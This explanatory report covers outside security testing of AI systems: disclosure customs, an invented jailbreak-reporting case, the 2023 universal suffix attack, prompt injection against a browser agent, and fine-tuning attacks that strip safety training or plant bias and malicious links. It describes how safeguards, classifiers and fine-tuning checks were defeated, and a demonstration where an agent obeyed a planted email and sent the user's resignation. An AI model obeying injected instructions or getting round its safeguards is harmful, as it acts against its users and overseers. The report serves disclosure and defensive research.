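# Outside security testing of AI systems: who tests, what is disclosed and how vendors respond

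## How a flaw in an AI system is found, reported and fixed

In outside security testing of AI systems, people who do not work for the company behind a system look for ways around its safeguards. Most of this work concerns large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Vendors, the companies that develop and offer these systems, add safeguards so that a model will refuse, for instance, to help write ransomware, but outsiders regularly get past them. Outsiders and vendors then follow customs that computer security has developed since the late 1980s, which only partly fit AI systems.

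*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system for reporting flaws, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to break a policy, written or unwritten, about safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. This covers both a leak of private data and a chatbot that explains how to make a poison. The older software term "vulnerability" is usually narrower.

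### The layers of a deployed system

Commercial chatbots have several safeguards. The vendor gives the model safety training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. The vendor also runs safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It sets rules for who may use the system and for what, and it monitors past use for patterns of abuse. Anthropic, the vendor of the Claude models, lists much the same four layers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that no single layer is perfect, but an attacker has to deal with all of them together, which engineers call defence in depth. OpenAI, the vendor of ChatGPT, describes its own approach in the same terms.

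Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, which means they sometimes refuse users' ordinary work. OpenAI's account rules forbid attempts to circumvent its safeguards. The company uses automated systems to flag suspicious accounts and can withdraw access. When another company builds on its models, OpenAI can block a single end user, and it can cut off the whole organisation after repeated violations.

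A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards without changing the model itself. The prompt must defeat the model's safety training and, if classifiers are running, get past those too, or the answer never reaches the user. Monitoring may still catch the attempt afterwards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. Vendors most fear universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests.

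A fine-tuning attack changes the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, and some vendors sell it so that customers can adapt a model to their own work. An attacker can use the same service to remove the model's safety training, and the altered model may then answer a dangerous question asked in plain words. Classifiers can still block the exchange if the vendor also runs them on customised models.

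Robustness is how well safeguards hold against someone trying to defeat them. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If that is right, outsiders will keep reporting flaws however good the safeguards become, and how a vendor handles those reports is part of its defences.

### Who does the testing

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* sorts testers by their relationship to the vendor. The vendor's own staff are the first party. An invited tester, or second party, is an outsider the vendor gives access to on agreed terms. These may include a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the tester to reveal findings without the vendor's consent. An independent researcher, or third party, has no contract with or invitation from the vendor.

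An independent researcher has no duty to the vendor to keep findings secret, but typically has the same access and terms of service as any customer. Longpre and Appel point out that these terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and that a broad reading of them can deter honest testing. They ask vendors for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. A law can also provide this protection. Some arrangements, such as bug bounties, fall between the categories. In a bug bounty, the vendor sets the rules and rewards and pays outsiders for valid flaw reports, but may never have met the participants.

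### How software security came to coordinate disclosure

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the early internet. According to Communications of the ACM, the worm led directly to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November. The team, now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities ever since, according to its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

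Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. During this delay, called the embargo, the people involved keep the flaw secret. The vendor, the finder or both then publish an advisory, a notice that describes the problem and how users can protect themselves. A coordinator, of which CERT/CC is the oldest, passes a report to all affected vendors and arranges its publication.

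The length of the embargo was disputed from early on. Critics of CERT/CC's practices started the Bugtraq mailing list in 1993, and its members published vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every reported vulnerability 45 days after the first report, even if there was no patch, except in special circumstances. It continued to withhold exploits, the code that shows how to use a vulnerability, as Government Technology reported at the time. The 45-day rule still applies, though many security researchers now allow 90 days. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* acknowledges that 45 days can be tough for a large organisation. It defends the deadline on the grounds that, in CERT/CC's experience, people who find vulnerabilities often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act when there is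 no responsible route to publication.

The main alternatives to this practice are private reporting and immediate publication. A tester who reports privately tells only the vendor, which may then warn its own customers or nobody. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists two motives for this approach: hoping that attackers will not learn of the problem and wanting to avoid bad press. It also notes that data on the results of complete silence are hard to find because the vulnerabilities stay hidden. This secrecy is a serious weakness because outsiders cannot tell whether the vendor fixed anything.

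In full disclosure, the finder immediately publishes all the details of a flaw, typically with working attack code and sometimes without warning the vendor. Supporters argue that this lets users defend themselves and demand action, and lets other researchers confirm the finding. Critics object that attackers can read the same details, perhaps weeks before a fix exists. Many finders choose limited disclosure, publishing enough for users to protect themselves but withholding the technical details that would speed up an attack.

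### One report, from March to April

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the handling of a software vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Deployment comes last because customers have to install the patch. This phase is almost unnecessary for an AI model that runs only on the vendor's computers, because the vendor can change the system for everybody at once. Reproducing the flaw, however, needs its own step. The invented case below uses real rules and obstacles.

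On 2 March 2026 a doctoral student with an ordinary paid account notices that framing a request in a certain way gets a chatbot to answer questions it otherwise refuses about malicious software. The process can stop here if the vendor's automated systems flag her and it closes her account without knowing what she is doing, or if she decides not to report the flaw. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers keep quiet because they lack legal protection and have nowhere suitable to send a finding.

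To reproduce the flaw, the tester puts 20 forbidden questions to the chatbot from 3 to 9 March, asking each one ten times in her framing. The chatbot answers 124 of the 200 attempts (62 per cent). She repeats the test on another company's model, which answers 44 (22 per cent). She would have to stop if her account were suspended, and an unannounced update to either model could make her results unreliable. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users of hosted models cannot readily see which version they are using.

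On 10 March she reports the flaw to the first vendor, following the outline that Longpre and Appel recommend: the system, the times of the tests, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, the policy it violates and how often the bad answer appears. She adds that she plans to publish on 24 April, 45 days later. For the second vendor she finds only a general customer-service address, so she sends that half of the finding to CERT/CC, a coordinator. Finding the right address takes time even for experts, and Longpre and colleagues found that vendors often keep two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report. CERT/CC declines some valid reports because the severity is low or its staff lack time.

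By 24 March the first vendor has repeated her tests and must grade the severity of the flaw. Reports are most easily dropped at this stage, because the vendor can call the flaw out of scope or grade it so low that no engineer works on it. Cattell and colleagues warn that a vendor might also reject a valid report by asserting that the system is performing within its normal error rate, a claim outsiders cannot verify. There is no accepted scale for settling such disputes, although Anthropic published a draft of one for cybersecurity jailbreaks in 2026. In the invented case, the vendor grades the flaw as medium because the framing gets the system to answer many questions it would otherwise refuse, but the answers add little to what public tools already offer.

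The vendor mitigates the flaw on 14 April by switching on a retrained classifier. The student runs her 200 attempts again and 6 succeed, or 3 per cent. Only the vendor can make this fix, and it has reason to go slowly because a stricter classifier annoys paying customers. When Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 classifier in June 2026, the new version flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Nobody outside the vendor can compel it to accept that drawback, and the student's only means of pressure is the date she has announced.

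CERT/CC shares draft advisories one to two weeks before publication, so the second company, which has answered none of the earlier messages, receives one in mid-April. When a vendor doesn't respond, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes. Vendors may ask for more time, which CERT/CC negotiates. It may also decide not to publish, but the reporter can still disclose her finding whenever she likes. The vendor could have forbidden this if she had been an invited tester under an NDA. On 24 April she publishes the type of weakness and the success rates but not the exact wording. A leak, or evidence that criminals were already using the framing, would have justified publishing sooner.

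### Where software practice fits AI models badly

CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* says that in AI it is not always clear which disclosure policies people expect, or what "fixing" a vulnerability might mean. The student's remaining 3 per cent illustrates part of the problem. When a programmer corrects a faulty line of code, the old attack normally fails every time. But a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester can measure a flaw only as a rate, and a repair lowers that rate without necessarily bringing it to zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 3 per cent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The repair is still useful, because monitoring may detect 50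 suspicious requests from one account.

Variation also makes it harder to decide what counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, and even thousands might only lead the developer to update the training data. A report of an easy procedure that reliably evades the filter is valuable. There are also outputs that a developer would not tolerate even once. Where a finding falls between these extremes has to be judged case by case, because a model has no clear-cut "exploited" state that would settle the question.

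A software patch can remove the cause of a vulnerability, but after a vendor blocks one jailbreak prompt, a reworded version or another prompt of the same type may still work. Retraining a classifier on many variants blocks more prompts but doesn't guarantee that all of them will fail. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture and redefining its purpose as deeper remedies. None of these is easy to do in 45 days. Anthropic says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. An advisory about a jailbreak may therefore describe a family of attacks that still partly works, whereas readers of a software advisory can install an update and be safe.

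Some flaws are transferable, meaning they work on the systems of several vendors, as the student's framing did. Software has a similar problem when many products contain the same borrowed code, and coordinators trace who uses it. Affected AI companies may share no code, so the only way to learn whose systems are vulnerable may be to test each one. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to notify every company separately. The first vendor to publish a fix may also alert attackers to a weakness that its competitors don't yet know about. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites the prevalence of transferable flaws as a reason to build shared reporting channels urgently.

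The most persistent dispute is over whether a harmful answer is a security flaw. MITRE, which manages the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVE), defines a vulnerability by its negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison has leaked no secret and is still running, and whether its "integrity" has suffered depends on how the word is defined. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* uses a looser test, the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy, but people can still disagree about what the policy says. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, CERT/CC staff (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) asked what would follow if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. Three years later, Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE entries for such flaws that MITRE recognised. A method of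 evading the security company Cylance's malware detector had received a CERT/CC advisory but no CVE number.

For now, vendors decide for themselves which findings count as security flaws, and testers would not always agree. Anthropic, for example, does not treat it as a cybersecurity risk when someone gets Claude to reveal its system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, because it publishes those instructions anyway. That exclusion is easy to defend, but others are harder on testers. Longpre and Appel note that bug bounties that include AI systems often accept only security flaws, so a researcher who has found only that a model gives a dangerous answer may have no programme to report it to.

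## The 2023 suffix attack and OpenAI's statement on robustness

In the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people found jailbreaks by hand. Reddit users shared rules for a game in which the chatbot played a character without restrictions. Fast Company followed those rules in February 2023 and got ChatGPT to call the evidence for a flat Earth "overwhelming", according to its article *Computer scientists claim to have discovered ‘unlimited’ ways to jailbreak ChatGPT*. OpenAI was already using adversarial training, in which its other chatbots attacked ChatGPT to find weak points for the company to fix. But a new jailbreak appeared for every fix, according to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023).

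In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, showed that a computer could find jailbreaks automatically and in practically unlimited numbers. Their paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), describes a program that generates suffixes, strings of largely meaningless text that a user adds after a forbidden request. The same suffix could unlock many different requests, which made it universal, and could work on several vendors' systems, which made it transferable.

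### An attack built on open models

The program changes a suffix step by step and keeps the changes that make a model more likely to comply. To do this efficiently, it needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their commercial models secret, so the researchers worked on Vicuna and Guanaco, which anyone can download for free. They looked for suffixes that would get several of these models at once to comply with 25 harmful requests, then tried those suffixes on the commercial systems.

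The researchers were surprised that the suffixes worked on commercial models whose weights were secret, Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times. Meta had recently let anyone use its AI technology, and it defended that decision as a way to speed up progress and understand the risks better. The suffix attack gave Meta's critics a new argument, because attackers could now use open models to develop attacks on closed ones.

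Zou and colleagues sent 388 harmful requests to five commercial models, first without a suffix and then with one. They also counted how many requests succeeded with at least one of four suffixes.

| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | At least one of four suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
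| Claude Instant 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

All five models have long since had successors, and the two OpenAI models tested were the March 2023 versions. The paper's overview gives slightly higher rates for the OpenAI models, 87.9 and 53.6 per cent. The researchers showed examples for Bard, Google's PaLM 2 chatbot, but did not measure a rate.

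News reports and later papers tend to repeat the figures in the last column, which slightly overstate how well the attack worked. They allow the attacker four tries at each request. PaLM 2 was also set to vary its answers, so the researchers checked eight answers per suffix and counted a success if any of them complied, which makes up to 32 chances per request. An answer counted as complying if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, and nobody checked whether a set of instructions would have worked in practice. The table therefore shows how often the refusals failed, but not how much harm the answers could have done.

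In another respect, the figures are too low because they leave out human help. When one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had still failed on GPT-3.5, nearly all succeeded.

The differences between the models are harder to explain. GPT-4 resisted the attack better than GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 far better than Claude Instant 1, which might mean that newer safety training was working. Zou and colleagues acknowledged this trend but warned against relying on it. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it resembled GPT-3.5 more than the other models, and research on image recognition had already shown that attacks transfer easily between a model and its imitations. Zou and colleagues proposed building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4, developing suffixes on those, and checking whether the success rates rise.

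A filter may also explain Claude 2's result. Anthropic's chat page seemed to check requests for inappropriate content before the model saw them, although the version for programmers did not. Zou and colleagues expected little from such filters because, they wrote, similar detectors in image recognition had always failed when attackers targeted the detector and the model together. In one example, they also got past Claude 2's apparent filter by adding a preliminary step devised by a person. Vendors have since put much of their effort into such filters, which have worked better than Zou and colleagues predicted, though not well enough to prove them wrong.

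### A few days' notice

The researchers published on Thursday 27 July 2023. They had told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about their methods earlier that week, according to Metz, and had also shared preliminary results with Meta. The vendors therefore had a few days' notice, compared with the 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows for software.

Kolter told Wired, as Fast Company reported, that this was enough time to block the exact suffixes in the paper but not adversarial attacks in general. A longer embargo would probably have helped somewhat. In six weeks, a vendor could have used the researchers' program to generate thousands of suffixes and trained a filter on them. Waiting for a general defence was not feasible, because none was known. Researchers had tried for nearly a decade, without success, to stop similar attacks on image recognition, in which small changes to a picture make a program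 misidentify it.

A suffix that the researchers developed directly on Meta's Llama 2 chat model worked on 84 per cent of new requests, and Meta could not fix the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

The researchers published the method, their code and some of the suffixes. They held back other suffixes to limit misuse, a modest precaution since anyone with the code and enough computing power could produce new ones. Kolter gave Wired some unpublished examples for ChatGPT and Bard and added, "We have thousands of these." On the paper's website, Zou and colleagues justified publication mainly by arguing that any dedicated team would have discovered the technique anyway.

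The researchers expected the published suffixes to stop working eventually. The software developer Simon Willison reported on his blog that at least one still worked when he tried it on ChatGPT. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that OpenAI could patch the specific suffix, but that there were "infinitely more where that came from" and nobody knew how to patch the vulnerability in general.

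### What the vendors replied

Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, told Metz the company appreciated the disclosure. "We are consistently working on making our models more robust against adversarial attacks," she said. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, said Anthropic was researching ways to thwart such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". Elijah Lawal, a spokesman for Google, said the company had built important guardrails into Bard, "like the ones posited by this research", and would continue to improve them.

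Sellitto came closest to conceding that the problem was unsolved. The reply from Lawal, Google's spokesman, is hard to reconcile with the paper, which offers no proven defence. Zou and colleagues asked whether adversarial training against suffixes might work, but doubted that a model could undergo it without losing some ability. If Google had already built such a guardrail into Bard, the attack had got past it. Somesh Jha, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who also did research for Google, called the paper "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink how it built guardrails.

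Wong committed OpenAI only to working on the problem. Her statement was very probably true, given the adversarial training that the company was already doing, but it would also have been true if OpenAI had worked on the problem every day and made no progress. She gave no baseline for "more robust", no deadline and no attack success rate that OpenAI meant to bring down, so an outsider could never have shown that the company had failed to do what she said. She did not mention a fix, even for the suffixes that anyone could by then copy from the researchers' website. She also did not address the researchers' central claim, that no one knew how to stop attacks of this kind.

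In a fuller statement to Fast Company, OpenAI said it was "grateful" to the researchers and was developing "a general and agile way to fix model weaknesses" that new attacks revealed. OpenAI was trying to repair its models faster after somebody had found an attack, which is a different goal from building a model that withstands attacks nobody has tried. The company did not respond when the magazine asked whether the findings had surprised it or whether it already knew of the vulnerability.

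There were reasons to be brief. OpenAI had received the findings only days before, newspapers seldom print more than a sentence or two of a company's statement, and the next suffix could have made any reassuring figure look foolish. Still, a spokesperson could truthfully have said a good deal without having a general defence to announce:

- whether OpenAI had blocked the published suffixes and, if not, when it expected to;
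- that it knew of no way to block the whole class, and that the researchers knew of none either;
- that businesses building products on its models should not rely on refusals alone to prevent harm.

OpenAI could also have promised to run the researchers' program against each new model and publish the success rate. This would have taken some computing time and might have embarrassed the company, but customers and other researchers could then have checked whether its models were becoming "more robust". The omission matters more than OpenAI's lack of a fix, because no vendor had a fix.

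### A second warning in December

Four months later, another outside group, the security company Robust Intelligence, described an automated attack it had developed with Yale University in *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs* (2023). One language model keeps rewriting a forbidden request until another model answers it. The attack needs no access to weights, and it took about 29 queries on average, compared with about 38 for an earlier method. It also produces readable sentences, so a filter that looked for meaningless suffixes, perhaps the most obvious response to the July paper, would not have caught them.

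Robust Intelligence saw no obvious patch that would fundamentally fix the vulnerability. The company had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sold an "AI Firewall" and the same post invited readers to get in touch about it. But the work also appeared at the research conference NeurIPS as *Tree of Attacks*, which reports success on more than 80 per cent of requests against GPT-4 Turbo.

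Wired reported that the researchers said they had warned OpenAI and received no answer. OpenAI's reply to the magazine was nearly identical to the one Wong had given in July. The two attacks worked differently and needed different repairs, so a reply that fit both could contain little information about either. It also didn't give the researchers an acknowledgement of their report or a date for a repair.

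In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) stated in a safety update for the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies, that its models had become "significantly safer over time" and were less likely to produce harmful content "even under adversarial conditions like jailbreaks". It attributed this partly to smarter models and partly to its investment in safety research, but gave no figures for jailbreaks. *Tree of Attacks* reports that its method succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that same month. Both statements can be true, because a model may refuse far more of the jailbreaks that ordinary users try and still fail against a program that keeps rewriting its request. Without a published measure, readers could not tell which kind of robustness OpenAI had improved.

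### What vendors now consider attainable

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had said publicly that prompt injection would probably never go away. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a website, document or email, as Nolan (2025) explained in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI's statement concerned ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that is open to such attacks because ChatGPT can read pages, click and type in it on a user's behalf. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

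OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker the company trained to find weaknesses before criminals did. In one internal demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The browser agent read it and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI then trained Atlas against attacks like this one.

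The company added that it would need to "continuously strengthen our defenses", and that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The first phrase could have come from Wong's 2023 statement, which made no admission like the second. OpenAI evidently found that it could make such an admission and keep selling the product. Its remedy had changed less. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* reported that OpenAI was optimistic that a "rapid response loop" would keep reducing real-world risk, which is close to the "agile way to fix model weaknesses" of 2023. The main difference is that OpenAI now described its own automated search for new attacks, so it would not have to wait for outsiders to report them.

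The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected to the comparison with scams. It argued that people can learn to recognise a fraud, but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its own agent, so the comparison shifts responsibility to users or at least makes the failure seem acceptable. The objection is a good one, because the lack of a complete solution doesn't determine who should bear the consequences in the meantime, and the user in the demonstration had done nothing careless.

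Anthropic's view that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible is a prediction about every future system. The company has also argued, more cautiously, that perfect resistance is "not currently possible for any model provider", as quoted by Axios in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. This second claim describes the state of the art in 2026 and allows for the possibility that someone will invent a better defence.

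The prediction is plausible but unproven. Its best support is the long record of failure to stop similar attacks in image recognition. That record had already led Zou and colleagues to suggest that the nature of deep learning, the technique behind all these models, might make such attacks inevitable. They also cited a conjecture by Wolf and colleagues that training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it will always leave some prompt that brings it back. The conjecture concerns the model itself, so an attack on a deployed system can still fail because it takes too long or because the vendor closes the account first.

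If no vendor can stop every attack, defenses are best judged by how much effort a successful attack takes. Anthropic says it tries to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very laborious to produce. This effort can be measured, at least roughly. The UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that human testers spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters around its models, and found only one fully successful attack. This is much better than Zou and colleagues expected of filters in 2023. But the institute and others have continued to develop automated attacks, some of which now defeat the strongest filters that vendors have deployed.

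Hours of testing can also make a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the safeguards as "robust enough for a general release", and the trade publication VKTR reported that outsiders in a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If these safeguards were no stronger than the earlier classifiers, and equally skilled testers found a complete jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be *e*^(−1000/3700), or about 76 per cent. The clean result is therefore weak evidence of an improvement, and even weaker evidence of security against an automated attacker, which can make attempts faster than any human tester.

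A vendor can be more precise about a single known attack. Anthropic stated that its Fable 5 classifier, retrained in response to a jailbreak, blocked that jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases. OpenAI could have given a similar figure for the published suffixes in 2023. Such a figure comes from the vendor and covers only one technique, and an attacker who changes the method may do much better. However, another tester can repeat the measurement and dispute it.

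## Fine-tuning attacks on commercial models

The suffix attack of July 2023 worked without changing the models. In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. A customer uploads sample questions with the answers it would like, OpenAI trains a separate copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy over the internet. A travel company might do this to get short answers in its own style. OpenAI keeps the copy's weights secret, but the customer's examples help determine their values.

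Vendors cannot prevent fine-tuning attacks by blocking prompts. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make the sample answers more probable, and this can undo safety training, which also works by changing the weights. The attacker may then need no special prompt that the vendor could block. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, point out that a vendor could stop every jailbreak prompt and still be exposed through its fine-tuning service. Jailbreak prompts often make a model's answers worse, but they found that fine-tuning attacks usually reduce quality only a little. Three of the four OpenAI models in their comparison scored about as well on a standard knowledge test after the attack as before.

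The vendor still has some control over a fine-tuned model, because the model runs on the vendor's computers. The vendor can inspect the training data, test the finished model, check each answer and shut the model down.

### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

A team from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford attacked OpenAI's new fine-tuning service within weeks of its opening (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). The researchers collected 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers counted only answers graded 5 as harmful. The table gives their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

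| Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| 10 examples that encourage obedience but contain nothing harmful | 0.0% | 87.3% |
| A public collection of harmless instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Another collection of the same kind | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the model different standing instructions in each test. Training on the 10 openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Llama 2 was somewhat harder to alter. Training on 10 harmful examples raised its rate from 0.3 to 50 per cent, and training on 100 raised it to 80 per cent.

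The last two rows concern honest customers. Nobody designed those datasets to weaken a model, and many developers use them to make models more helpful. Qi and colleagues describe a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for schoolchildren and assumes the vendor's safeguards are still in place. If the tutor then gives a child dangerous advice, it is unclear under current law whether anyone would be liable. The vendor supplied a safe model, and the company did not know it had changed anything except the style of the answers.

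As with the suffix attack, these rates measure how often the model complied. Nobody tested whether the answers would have worked, and Qi and colleagues acknowledged that judging the practical danger would require experts in each field.

The researchers told OpenAI about the results before publication, but the paper does not say when. As far as they knew, none of their attacks had set off the checks on OpenAI's service. They wrote that they were still discussing improvements with the company, and that it might introduce defences that would prevent other researchers from reproducing the attacks. They considered this acceptable if it made the models safer. They withheld their most realistic test requests and nearly all of the altered models' answers. They planned to release their code, arguing that it would give attackers little help because ordinary fine-tuning already weakened the safeguards.

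### FAR.AI's tests, 2023 to 2025

Two months later, OpenAI was offering fine-tuning of GPT-4, its strongest model, and had a filter that rejected openly harmful training data. Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit institute in Berkeley, submitted sets of 10 and 100 harmful examples, and the filter rejected both. It also rejected 340 examples that another team had earlier used to remove GPT-4's safeguards. OpenAI was evidently responding to published attacks, though not necessarily to the report from Qi and colleagues. Harmful examples still worked on GPT-3.5, the model named in that report.

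The filter let harmless data through, but training on such data could still make a model answer harmful requests. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, fine-tuned GPT-4 on 100 innocuous questions and answers, and its rate of harmful answers to 520 forbidden requests rose from 0.8 to 71.2 per cent. Training on a combination of two harmless datasets raised it to 80.8 per cent. The researchers got these rates only with a simple addition to each request, which had no such effect on the original GPT-4. Without the addition, the model trained on the combined data gave harmful answers only 3.5 per cent of the time, so a vendor that tested it with unaltered requests might have judged it safe.

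Pelrine and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Jain and colleagues, who proposed that fine-tuning puts a shallow "wrapper" around a model and changes little underneath. The vendor's safety training would then be one such wrapper, which even harmless fine-tuning could replace with a neutral one. If so, a better filter for harmful training examples would not solve the problem.

In *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs*, FAR.AI's public summary of this work, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) state that "as few as 15 harmful examples" could remove GPT-4's core safeguards. In the experiment behind that number, the researchers hid 15 hostile answers about Hillary Clinton in a larger set of harmless data. After the training, GPT-4 gave negative answers to 6 of 20 questions about her, compared with 1 before. With 30 examples, all 20 answers were negative. This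 shows how easily someone could build a biased chatbot that looks impartial, but it is a narrower result than getting a model to answer any dangerous request.

Other experiments caused more direct harm to third parties. One altered model gave correct email addresses for 10 of 20 AI researchers, though most were easy to guess from the person's name. Another inserted a web address the attacker had chosen into sample code in three of four trials, so a programmer who copied the code might have downloaded a virus.

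By 2024 OpenAI had added a second check, a test of the finished model. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on data that included a few harmful examples, and OpenAI detected the result and disabled both fine-tuned models. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had no such check, and the same attack weakened them. GPT-4o still passed the check after the researchers trained it on slanted material about Joe Biden, which left it strongly biased.

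FAR.AI then found a way past both checks. According to *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), the researchers had the idea in the morning, built the attack in the afternoon, and by evening had GPT-4o answering virtually any question they asked. The attack, which FAR.AI calls jailbreak-tuning, trains a model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell as low as 3.6 per cent.

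Newer models are not necessarily safer. In tests on 24 open models, Bowen and colleagues found that larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour from fewer examples. Google's Gemma 2 series was an exception, and the researchers could not determine why. The same ability that helps a large model learn a customer's task may also help it learn an attacker's, which would help explain the finding.

In February 2025 FAR.AI reported fine-tuning attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an attacker can train R1 without the vendor's knowledge. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) scored the models on a scale that combines willingness to answer with how specific and convincing the answer is. No model scored above 6 per cent before the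 training, and all four scored over 80 per cent after it. The full paper, published in July, added newer models and put the average cost of an attack on the closed models at about $50 and the training time at one and a half to four hours. Attacking GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's latest model open to fine-tuning, took ten minutes of an engineer's work and less than an hour in all.

FAR.AI does not say in its three public posts whether or when it told the vendors, and it quotes no replies from them, so readers cannot tell from the posts how long a vendor had to act or whether it tried. FAR.AI was more open with its materials than Qi and colleagues had been. In 2025 it published training data and software so that vendors and researchers could test fine-tuning services themselves. Attackers can use the same files, but withholding them would probably have gained vendors little time, since the method took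 only an afternoon to build.

### A bounty and permission to publish

Researchers from Stanford, the University of Toronto, the software company ServiceNow and FAR.AI had a better documented exchange with the vendors in 2025. For *No, of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2025) spent about $85 to fine-tune GPT-4o and then sent it 300 harmful requests. The model complied with 57 per cent of them, up from 8.6 per cent before fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud service, and its rate rose from 1.3 to 72 per cent.

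The researchers' altered models typically begin with a refusal and then answer the request anyway. The refusal can mislead a safety classifier, and it makes checking only the first few words useless. The training data also looked ordinary to OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 10.2 per cent of it, compared with 9.8 per cent of the harmless collection from which the researchers started. A vendor could not have rejected data like this without turning away many honest customers.

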